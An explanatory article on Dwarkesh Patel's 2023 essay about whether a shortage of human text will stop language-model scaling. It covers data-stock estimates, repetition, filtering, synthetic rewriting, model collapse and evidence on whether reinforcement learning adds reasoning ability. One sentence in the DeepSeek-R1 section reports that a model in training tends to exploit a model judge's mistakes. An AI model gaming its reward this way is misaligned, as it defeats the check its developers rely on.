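# Synthetic data and self-play as the answer to the data wall in Dwarkesh Patel's "Will Scaling Work?"

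## The 2023 essay and its two positions

A large language model is a neural network that learns to write by predicting text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it processes a very large body of human writing and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to better predict each next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three quarters of an English word. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means using more parameters, more text and more computing power. They can buy more chips to train models with more parameters, but they can't buy another internet's worth of human writing. At some point, called the data wall, training will need more human-written text than exists or than anyone can obtain.

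On 26 December 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, host of the interview show Dwarkesh Podcast, published *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an essay on whether the data wall would stop progress and when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means roughly AI that can automate most cognitive labour. The essay is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. Neither speaks for Patel, who gives his own view in the conclusion. The characters begin with data, and Patel's conclusion depends on that part of the debate. They also argue about whether benchmarks measure intelligence and whether predicting text requires an understanding of the world.

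The proposed remedy is to have models make their own training material. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, whether new text, rewritten human text or worked solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Strictly, self-play is training in which a model produces its own opponents, tasks or judgements. Patel uses the term loosely for almost any training on a model's own output, and one commenter asked what it meant.

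### The 100,000-fold shortfall

The Skeptic opens by predicting that high-quality text will run out in 2024, which was close to a published forecast. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated the stock of high-quality text (books, news, scientific papers, filtered web pages) at about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, and gave a median exhaustion date of mid-2024.

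Patel then argues that training an AI that can write a scientific paper would take about 1e35 (a one followed by 35 zeros) FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. Such a run would need five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) more data than seems to exist. He worries that people hear "five orders of magnitude" as "five times" and assume that a couple of doublings in efficiency will close the gap.

Patel does not show the working, but it is short. The rule behind it comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. For a fixed computing budget, they found, a developer gets the best model by growing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat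 Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same amount of compute. Chinchilla's ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal scaling. The other ingredient is the cost of a training run. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, processing one token touches each parameter about six times, twice on the forward pass through the network and four times on the way back. So:

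compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With one parameter for every 20 tokens, compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens², so tokens ≈ √(compute ÷ 0.3). For 1e35 FLOPs, that is about 5.8e17 tokens.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Optimal parameters | Optimal tokens | Multiple of 6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1 |
| 1e30 | 91 trillion | 1,800 trillion | about 300 |
| 1e35 | 29,000 trillion | 580,000 trillion | about 100,000 |

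The Skeptic must think that roughly 6 trillion tokens exist, since 5.8e17 divided by 100,000 is about 6 trillion. This is the very bottom of the range that Villalobos and colleagues gave, since 4.6 trillion words make about 6 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal run of 1e25 FLOPs would also use about that many tokens, and Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool from a research institute that tracks AI trends, gave 1e25 as the order of magnitude of the largest run up to 2023. The Skeptic is in effect assuming that the biggest existing model had already used up the good text. But Meta trained its small Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens soon afterwards, and Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, an update of the 2022 forecast, put the usable stock near 300 trillion, which would cut the shortfall to about 2,000-fold.

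The 1e35 figure is softer still. Patel defines it in a footnote as the compute at which a scaled-up model could write something as long as a scientific manuscript that nobody could tell from human work. This is the test in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, and a rough calculation with that method recovers the number. It starts from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

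loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink with scale, and their sum measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's writing from a human's. At 1e35 FLOPs the sum is about 0.0054. A judge who starts from even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs about 2.2 units of evidence, or about 400 tokens. Epoch AI assumed that real people need about 53 times as many, based on the median guess in an internal poll, which brings the total to about 22,000 tokens. On a logarithmic scale, this is the middle of the 2,000 to 222,000 token range that Epoch AI took as the threshold for AI able to transform science.

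This kind of reasoning more naturally gives an upper limit on the compute needed than a minimum, because there may be ways to make a model good at science that take far less compute than training it to imitate scientists until no one can tell the difference. A reader objected in the comments at Dwarkesh Podcast that Patel had written that AI needs at least 1e35 FLOPs, where the method supports "at most". Another commenter defended 1e35 as a central estimate and added that it could even be too low, because the formula comes from internet text rather than scientific reasoning. The first reader mostly withdrew the objection, though he still expected the true figure to be far smaller. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, a walk-through of the method, found that plausible changes to the assumptions about human judges could move the forecast date by decades. *A proposed method for forecasting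 AI*, an early post on the approach, gave a central range of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOPs. At the lower end, the Skeptic's shortfall drops from 100,000-fold to about 300-fold.

The 20-to-1 rule is better supported. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, produced results consistent with it, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main conclusions hold under sizable changes to the inputs. But 1e35 FLOPs is eleven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that extrapolating so far is uncertain. In one of their three methods, tokens grew slightly faster than parameters, a difference that would roughly triple the data a developer needs at that scale.

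The shortfall remains large, though its exact size is uncertain. The Skeptic grants that algorithms will use data more efficiently, that images and video will add to the stock, and that developers can repeat text or put it in a better order. But he says these are one-off gains, while the demand for data grows exponentially. Developers also can't close the gap by building a bigger model and training it on less data. Patel says in a footnote that departing from the optimal ratio can cover a slight deficit, but the loss formula implies that it can't cover a large one. If the number of tokens stays at 6 trillion, the last term stays at about 0.11 however many parameters the model has, which is about 25 times its value in the 1e35 run. Developers often depart from the ratio in the other direction, overtraining a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter so that it is cheap to run, and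 this uses up text faster.

### The Skeptic on self-play

The remaining option is training on the model's own output, which the Skeptic compares with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. The rules of Go determined who won each game, so the program could learn from as many games as its computers had time to play, without a human marking any of them.

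The Skeptic objects that novel reasoning has no such win condition, because nothing at the end of an argument shows whether it was a good one. He adds that language models had so far been unable to correct their own reasoning. The 2023 essay refers only to win conditions, but researchers have since drawn the same line between verifiable domains and the rest. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the corresponding training method, RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code and returns plus or minus one.

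He also objects to the amount of compute these methods need. Those for mathematics and code tended to use tree search, which branches over possible next steps and runs the whole model again at every branch. AlphaGo needed a huge amount of compute to search the moves of one board game, and the space of possible human thoughts is far larger. This compute would come on top of pretraining, where by his count 1e35 FLOPs was already nine orders of magnitude beyond the biggest models of the day.

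His last objection is about what RL does to a model. By 2023 developers were using RL widely, in two main forms. In RL from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model judges answers against written principles. The Skeptic says both methods bring out abilities that the model already had from pretraining, or suppress unwelcome ones. Nobody had shown that RL raises a model's underlying ability. This is the easiest of his three objections to test, and researchers have since tested it.

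These points reflect the Skeptic's broader suspicion that large language models do not generalize. By his estimate, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had read 20,000 years' worth of human input and still reasoned poorly, so even two billion years' worth might not help. He argues that a new architecture would not solve the problem, because it would have to improve on the transformer, the design behind current models, by more than the transformer improved on its predecessor from the 1990s.

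### The Believer's case

The Believer finds it strange to focus on the data shortage. If the only thing missing is a bigger internet, then a program of a few hundred lines could have produced a human-level mind from enough text, which he thinks should astonish people more than the shortage does. Models became capable even though most of their training data is irrelevant commercial junk and predicting the next token has little to do with the work people want from them. So he would not be surprised if synthetic data simply worked too.

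That is more a mood than an argument, but he also has stronger points, the first of which is about timing. GPT-4 had been out for eight months, and rival labs had only just matched it, so researchers were only beginning to try self-play with models good enough for it. The lack of public results in December 2023 was therefore weak evidence about whether the method could work.

The Believer then explains why the quality of the starting model matters. RL can only reward successes that occur. If a freshly pretrained base model solves a certain kind of problem once in a million tries, a batch of 100 attempts will almost never contain a success to reinforce. If it succeeds once in 100 tries, the batch will contain at least one success about 63% of the time. The Believer says that training on those successes raises the rate to 10 in 100, then 90 in 100, and the developer moves on to harder problems.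 He imagines a model that has mastered 500-line changes to a program starting on 1,000-line ones. The Skeptic cites GPT-4's 1.7% score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, to show how weak the models are at real work, but that rate is high enough for the Believer's process to begin.

The argument still depends on a way to recognize success, so the missing win condition is still a problem. The Believer replies that a model can be an imperfect judge of reasoning as long as it is better at judging reasoning than at producing it, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. He thinks the gap plainly exists, and cites Constitutional AI and the everyday experience that GPT-4 is better at explaining what is wrong with an answer than at finding the right one. In a footnote he suggests that a mediocre judge may even be preferable. In a generative adversarial network,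 an older technique, one network learns to produce images that a second cannot tell from real ones. If the second network is too strong, it rejects everything and the first learns nothing.

This is probably the weakest part of his case. A model that notices errors in familiar kinds of problems may still fail to recognize a good new idea, and a judge with systematic blind spots would pass them on to the model it trains. One reader at Dwarkesh Podcast objected that feeding a model its own output seems to add no information to what it already has. Another replied that the process does need something from outside, such as a reward or a hint, but that this is much easier to get than a second internet's worth of data. The reply holds where a proof checker or a test suite can provide that outside signal, but it is disputed whether a model's own opinion can provide it too.

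The Believer cites human evolution as a precedent. Our primate ancestors showed little sign of quickly grasping and applying new insights. Once they had language, culture and genes began to shape each other, and brains got better at understanding the symbols that other, similar brains produced. He considers this closely analogous to models learning from the output of their own copies. The analogy is suggestive, but hunger, weather and other people could always correct what humans told each other, and a model learning from its own text has no such check unless someone builds one.

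Finally, the Believer appeals to the confidence of researchers. Almost all those Patel had spoken to at the big laboratories were confident that self-play would succeed, though confidentiality kept almost all of them from saying why. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast earlier that year that there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more. He said he should not go into details, but "my guess is that this will not be a blocker." The Skeptic replies that these people have money and feelings invested in scaling, and that their confidence is not evidence that RL can make up a shortfall of many orders of magnitude.

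### Common ground and Patel's odds

Despite their differences, the Skeptic and the Believer both leave scaling dependent on some form of self-play or synthetic data. The Skeptic says outright that there is no other way round the data bottleneck, and the Believer never offers one. Patel, writing in his own voice, agrees with both. He thinks that models could automate most cognitive labour if they reached the irreducible loss, but that they will never get near it without synthetic data.

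Patel puts 70% on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware reaching AGI by 2040, and 30% on the Skeptic being right. He calls these odds tentative and assumes that what the labs were keeping secret would make him expect AGI sooner. The two numbers add up to 100%, so they leave no room for language models reaching AGI later, say in 2045. If AGI by this route requires synthetic data or self-play to work, his odds also imply, though he doesn't say so, at least a 70% chance that one of them does. That is a lot of confidence in methods for which, as his Skeptic keeps saying, there was no public evidence at scale.

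The Believer and the Skeptic disagree on three questions. The first is how much human text is left and how far model-generated text can extend it. The second is whether RL gives a model new ability in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, or only brings out ability it already had from pretraining. The third is whether any of these methods can work for reasoning that no program can check, a question Patel returned to in 2026.

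## How much human text is left and how far generated text can stretch it

### The stock of public text

Villalobos and colleagues started their 2024 estimate of 300 trillion tokens with the part of the web that search engines can find. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that four bytes make about one token, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they ran a simulation to account for the uncertainty in each number, the median total was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

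Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from other researchers' filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without losing much performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the team treated as multiplying the supply by three to five. With middle values, 510 × 0.2 × 4 comes to about 400 trillion tokens. The team's summary puts the total at around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion tokens of that are distinct text. The rest is the expected benefit of repeating it, so adding a further allowance for repetition to the 300 trillion would count that benefit twice.

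The 2022 forecast was much lower because it assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half curated sources, such as books and scientific papers, which are scarce. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated sources, which raised the estimate about fivefold. The finding that repeating text does little harm raised it by another factor of two to five.

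To estimate when the stock will run out, the team projected the size of training sets, which had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If developers train compute-optimally, the largest run will use the whole stock in about 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027 at five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, and to 2025 at 100 times.

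Epoch AI does not seem to have updated these figures. Neither its *Data Insights* from September to December 2026 nor the issues of its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, from May to August cover the stock of text or the size of training sets. The training-set sizes that developers have published have not grown as fast as projected. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth of 2.4-fold a year would have taken the largest sets to about 86 trillion by 2026. But *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion for a leading Chinese model, and among newer models, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion.

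The biggest American laboratories, which would hit the data wall first, keep their training figures secret. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the largest pretraining runs at about 5e26 FLOPs. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 41 trillion tokens, a small part of the stock. However, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. At 100 times, the same compute would use ten times as many tokens, or about 410 trillion, which is more than Epoch AI estimates exist. The wall could therefore be some years away or already here, depending on how much the laboratories overtrain their models.

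### The Skeptic's sum with the newer figure

Dividing the Skeptic's data requirement by Epoch AI's newer estimate of the text stock gives a shortfall of about 1,900-fold, with a range of 580-fold to 5,800-fold across Epoch AI's interval. Neither Patel nor Epoch AI has published this calculation.

This shortfall is still far too large for one-off savings to close. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including private messages and closed platforms, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens, and that all images and video would add the equivalent of another 1,650 trillion. Even if a developer could get and use all of it, the run would still need about 120 times as much data. Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

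The answer depends much more on the compute requirement than on the stock of text. If 1e30 FLOPs, the low end of Epoch AI's early range, were enough, the shortfall would be only sixfold, which a developer might cover with a bigger model. Villalobos and colleagues used the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues for a toy calculation that held the data at 300 trillion tokens and let the number of parameters grow. Progress levelled off after a gain equivalent to about two more orders of magnitude of compute, enough to go from roughly 3e28 FLOPs to 3e30. So the Skeptic's problem nearly disappears on the most favourable assumptions, but it remains about as hopeless as he says on his own assumptions.

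### Repeating text and filtering it less

The evidence on repetition comes mainly from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model saw 178 billion different tokens once, and another of the same size saw 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. From all the runs they fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth:

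effective tokens = distinct tokens × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−repeats ÷ 15)))

Four passes over a text, the first plus three repeats, are worth 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. At that limit, 100 trillion distinct tokens are worth 1,600 trillion, and the 1e35 run would need 360 times that. Even this limit is optimistic, because the formula does not account for some models getting worse when they went over the same text too often. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in Python code was worth up to a doubling of the text, even for tests in ordinary language.

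Developers can also discard less text. Epoch AI excludes 60% to 90% of the web from its estimate for poor quality, and Mohri and colleagues tested whether that is necessary. They took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models on each sample either whole or after one of five standard filters. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They then increased the number of parameters and passes until performance stopped improving or their computing budget ran out. Small models did better on filtered text. But on a sample of 670 million tokens, models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than with any of the five filters.

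They even added documents with the words in random order. A 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough did better on real text plus twice as much scrambled text than on the real text alone. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can keep junk separate and still learn something from it. In a scrambled sentence about Paris being the capital of France, "Paris" and "France" still appear together. They expect false statements to do more damage, but in a small check of Common Crawl, documents that supported the right answer to a factual question were at least ten times as common as ones that contradicted it.

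This would loosen the quality limit on the stock, but only with a great deal of compute. The larger the body of text, the more training it takes before unfiltered text beats filtered text. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that the full 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl will beat one commonly used filtered version at about 1e30 FLOPs, some 2,000 times the largest runs they cite. Even if a developer could use every page that Epoch AI excludes, the stock would grow at most tenfold, and the 1e35 run would still be short of text by a factor of about 190.

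Other experiments from 2026 mostly agree. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that models trained only on the best tier of text fell behind beyond 1e21 FLOPs, and that labelling text by quality worked better than discarding the worst. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that small German models kept improving on a small, strictly filtered set well past four passes, but this barely conflicts with the other results, because Mohri and colleagues also found that filters help when models are small.

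Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested up to 32 repetitions and found that these models overfit more than ordinary ones, meaning they memorize the training text and get worse at predicting other text. Using all the unfiltered text once worked better than repeating a strictly filtered part of it, and a compromise between the two probably worked better than either. Muennighoff and colleagues tested only ordinary models, so their finding that four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text may be too optimistic for a model like Kimi K2.

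### How much better data has helped

Patel returned to the subject in September 2026 in an experiment with Jerry Han. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 1e19 FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so newer data helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

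The 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public collections drew on the whole web and used much better filters, including classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Most of the 12-fold gain therefore seems to have come from finding and choosing better human text rather than having more of it. In one respect this makes the data wall worse, because a stricter filter leaves less text to train on.

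Patel and Han are cautious about extending their results to larger models. Their biggest runs used about 50 million times less compute than the frontier runs that Mohri and colleagues cite. The choice of training data matters a great deal for a small model because its capacity is limited, whereas a large model may do better with nearly all the available data. Patel and Han also think that comparing efficiency undervalues work on model design, much of which made very large training runs possible. Both caveats suggest that data choice would matter less at the frontier than the 12-to-3.7 split implies.

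They did not test synthetic data. They say that the labs obviously use it widely. They also say that if it can do little to extend human text, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

### Rewriting human text

The simplest kind of synthetic data is reworded human text. Kimi K2's developers had a model rewrite factual documents section by section, in various styles and from various points of view, and then checked that each new version kept the original meaning. To compare rewriting with plain repetition, they trained an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

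| Versions of the text | Passes | Correct answers on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewriting | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritings | 1 | 28.94% |

Rewriting clearly beat repetition, but most of the gain came from the first rewriting, which suggests that cleaner presentation helped more than variety. This was only one test on one kind of text. The developers rewrote each collection at most twice for the actual training run, and *Kimi K2* lists factual errors and the difficulty of scaling up among the unsolved problems.

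The broadest study of generated text in pretraining is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025). They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, using different mixtures of web and synthetic text. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rewritten in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The rest was new "textbooks" that a model wrote from a few keywords or an outline.

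Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the data budget was large. The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text and helped only as a smaller part of the mixture.

The biggest saving any of these methods offers is tenfold. If it held up to 1e35 FLOPs, it would cut the shortfall from 1,900-fold to 190-fold. It may not hold, because when Kang and colleagues increased the size of the model instead of the amount of data, a high share of synthetic text became less helpful. They also note that their results need checking on models with over 100 billion parameters. The savings from filtering less, repeating and rewriting can't simply be multiplied together, since all three work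 partly by getting more out of the same pages.

### Model collapse

The best-known objection to training on generated text is that it degrades models over time. Shumailov and colleagues, who formalized this as "model collapse", considered what happens when each model is trained on the previous one's output. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 37%. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. As more rare things disappear, the text becomes more uniform and less like human writing. Each model's mistakes also pass to the next.

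The usual reply is that this depends on replacing the human text. If the developer adds the generated documents to the originals instead, every later model can still learn the rare fact. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic data reduced the problem, though they say only that it helps to some extent.

Some researchers doubt that adding synthetic data is safe. According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues found that as little as 1% synthetic data was enough to cause collapse, though in a small model trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues ran much larger experiments and saw no sign of damage from rewritten text, but textbook-style text did show some of the predicted pattern. However, they tested only one round of training on synthetic data, and collapse is supposed to build up over many rounds.

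Developers would not replace their human text on purpose, but they may find it harder to tell which text is human. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, and some of that ends up on the web. Older archives remain available, and the copy of Common Crawl that Mohri and colleagues used stops before 2023. Developers therefore keep the human text they already have, but new web pages are a less reliable addition to it.

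### Rewording and new information

Even if synthetic text does no harm, it may not add much new information. A rewritten article contains the facts in the original, plus whatever the rewriting model added from its own training or made up. Rewriting helped Kimi K2 better learn facts that were already in an encyclopedia, but no number of rewritings could have reliably taught it a fact the encyclopedia lacked.

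The results of Kang and colleagues point the same way. Their least useful kind of synthetic text was textbooks, which relied most on what the generating model had already learned. A generating model with 8 billion parameters produced better rewritings than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion, which had presumably learned much more, did no better than the 8-billion model and sometimes did worse. The value seems to have come mainly from the human source and the way the model presented it. If so, this kind of synthetic data makes better use of the existing internet but doesn't provide the second internet that the Skeptic says scaling needs.

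The distinction between rewording and new information is not absolute. A mathematical proof contains only what the axioms already imply, but people who know the axioms still learn from it. Similarly, a model could work out consequences that no human has written down, and developers could train the next model on them. The model would also produce many wrong ones, so developers would need a way to identify the right ones. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that synthetic data had shown most promise in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can easily check the result, and that it was unclear whether the method would work elsewhere.

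## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability where answers can be checked

In mathematics and programming, RLVR supplies the win condition that the Skeptic said was missing. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known detailed account of training a large model this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

### How the training works

DeepSeek took a base model and applied RLVR to it directly, without first training it on worked solutions. It called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

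1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each, setting out its reasoning before its answer.
2. A program marked every attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. It also gave credit for following the required layout. DeepSeek did not use a model as the judge, because in long RL runs the model in training tends to find answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.
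3. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization compared each attempt with the whole group of 16: advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. The update made the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. It also limited how far the model could move at once.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

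This is why the Believer cared about the starting model. At the 1% success rate in his example, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 15% of the time, but a training run covers many questions. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps included about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 questions. That many attempts would produce about 53,000 successes to learn from at a constant 1% success rate, but only about five at a rate of one in a million.

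### What DeepSeek's model learned

R1-Zero started well above 1%. Its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question, accuracy reached 86.7%, far above the average human contestant's.

The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use "wait" far more often. In an example that DeepSeek published, it stops partway through some algebra and goes back to the original equation. Nobody had given it examples of this behaviour. The program rewarded right answers, and attempts that included checking were presumably right more often. The Skeptic's claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning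 may have been fair in 2023, but it was out of date by January 2025.

It is less clear that RL created this habit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show a solution to an AIME problem by a base model without RL training. The model calculates that a town has a negative number of residents, writes that this is impossible and starts again. DeepSeek's own researchers, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), conclude in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that pretrained models already have great potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute unlock it. This is close to what the Skeptic said about RL, although he meant it as a criticism.

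### Testing for new ability with pass@k

Yue and colleagues tested the Skeptic's claim by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If RL teaches a model to solve new kinds of problems, the trained model should still beat its base model when both get hundreds of attempts. The base model should catch up if RL only makes the trained model find familiar solutions more often.

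With enough tries per problem, the base model can even outperform the RL-trained model. Suppose the base model solves one problem on 10% of tries and another on 1%. With 256 tries, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

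Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Other problems: pass@1 | Other problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
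| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, this model had gone through its problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its own 1.6 times. After step 150, this model kept improving on the problems it had practised but barely improved on others, so some of the lost range may come from overfitting. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also found that base models overtook RL models trained by other teams. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in up to 1,024 tries. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

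Lucky guesses inflate such figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would hit the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, and judged that the base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems it had clearly answered. They may have been generous, since the solution about the town's residents, which they present as correct, contains two addition errors of 100 that cancel out. But programs rarely pass a set of tests by luck, and the programming results followed the same pattern.

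The evidence that ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent is therefore fairly good, at least for the small and medium-sized models that academics can afford to train. How much this matters depends on the task. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right half the time, it will finish about one job in a million. If RL raises the rate to 95% a step, the model will finish more than one in three. The model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice it can now do a job it couldn't do before, and RL can start to reward success on the whole job.

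### Attempts to go beyond the base model

One reply to Yue and colleagues, associated with the 2025 project ProRL, is that most experiments stop too early. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can expand the range of problems a model solves, a possibility Yue and colleagues had left open.

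Cai and colleagues concentrated on questions where every attempt fails. They gave a model 256 tries at each training problem to find those at the edge of its ability. They then had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of these, trained the model on the solutions and applied RL. They did this three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain there means three more problems solved. Still, the result suggests that a small amount of outside help can substantially increase what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised a small model's performance at every number of tries. A laboratory with the strongest model has no such teacher, though people could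 write a few dozen solutions.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines more directly what RL changes. The researchers trained small models on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on chess puzzles. With chess, they could calculate the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. These effects partly offset each other, and pass@16 hardly changed for the larger models.

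Shen and colleagues take the rescued moves as evidence that RL does more than sharpen existing preferences. But a move with a probability of 4% would almost certainly turn up in 256 tries, so by Yue and colleagues' standard the original model could already make it. The two findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Puzzles that need a sequence of moves are a stronger case for new ability. If a puzzle needs three moves and the original model has a 5% chance of making each one, it would take about 8,000 tries on average to solve the puzzle.

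### How pretraining limits reinforcement learning

In the chess experiments, models with lower pretraining loss played better after a given amount of RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found much the same in mathematics, using a billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL rose, in one case from 5% to 32%, but starting RL on a weakly pretrained model gave poor results. If this holds for much larger models, RL adds to what developers get from text, but they still need the text.

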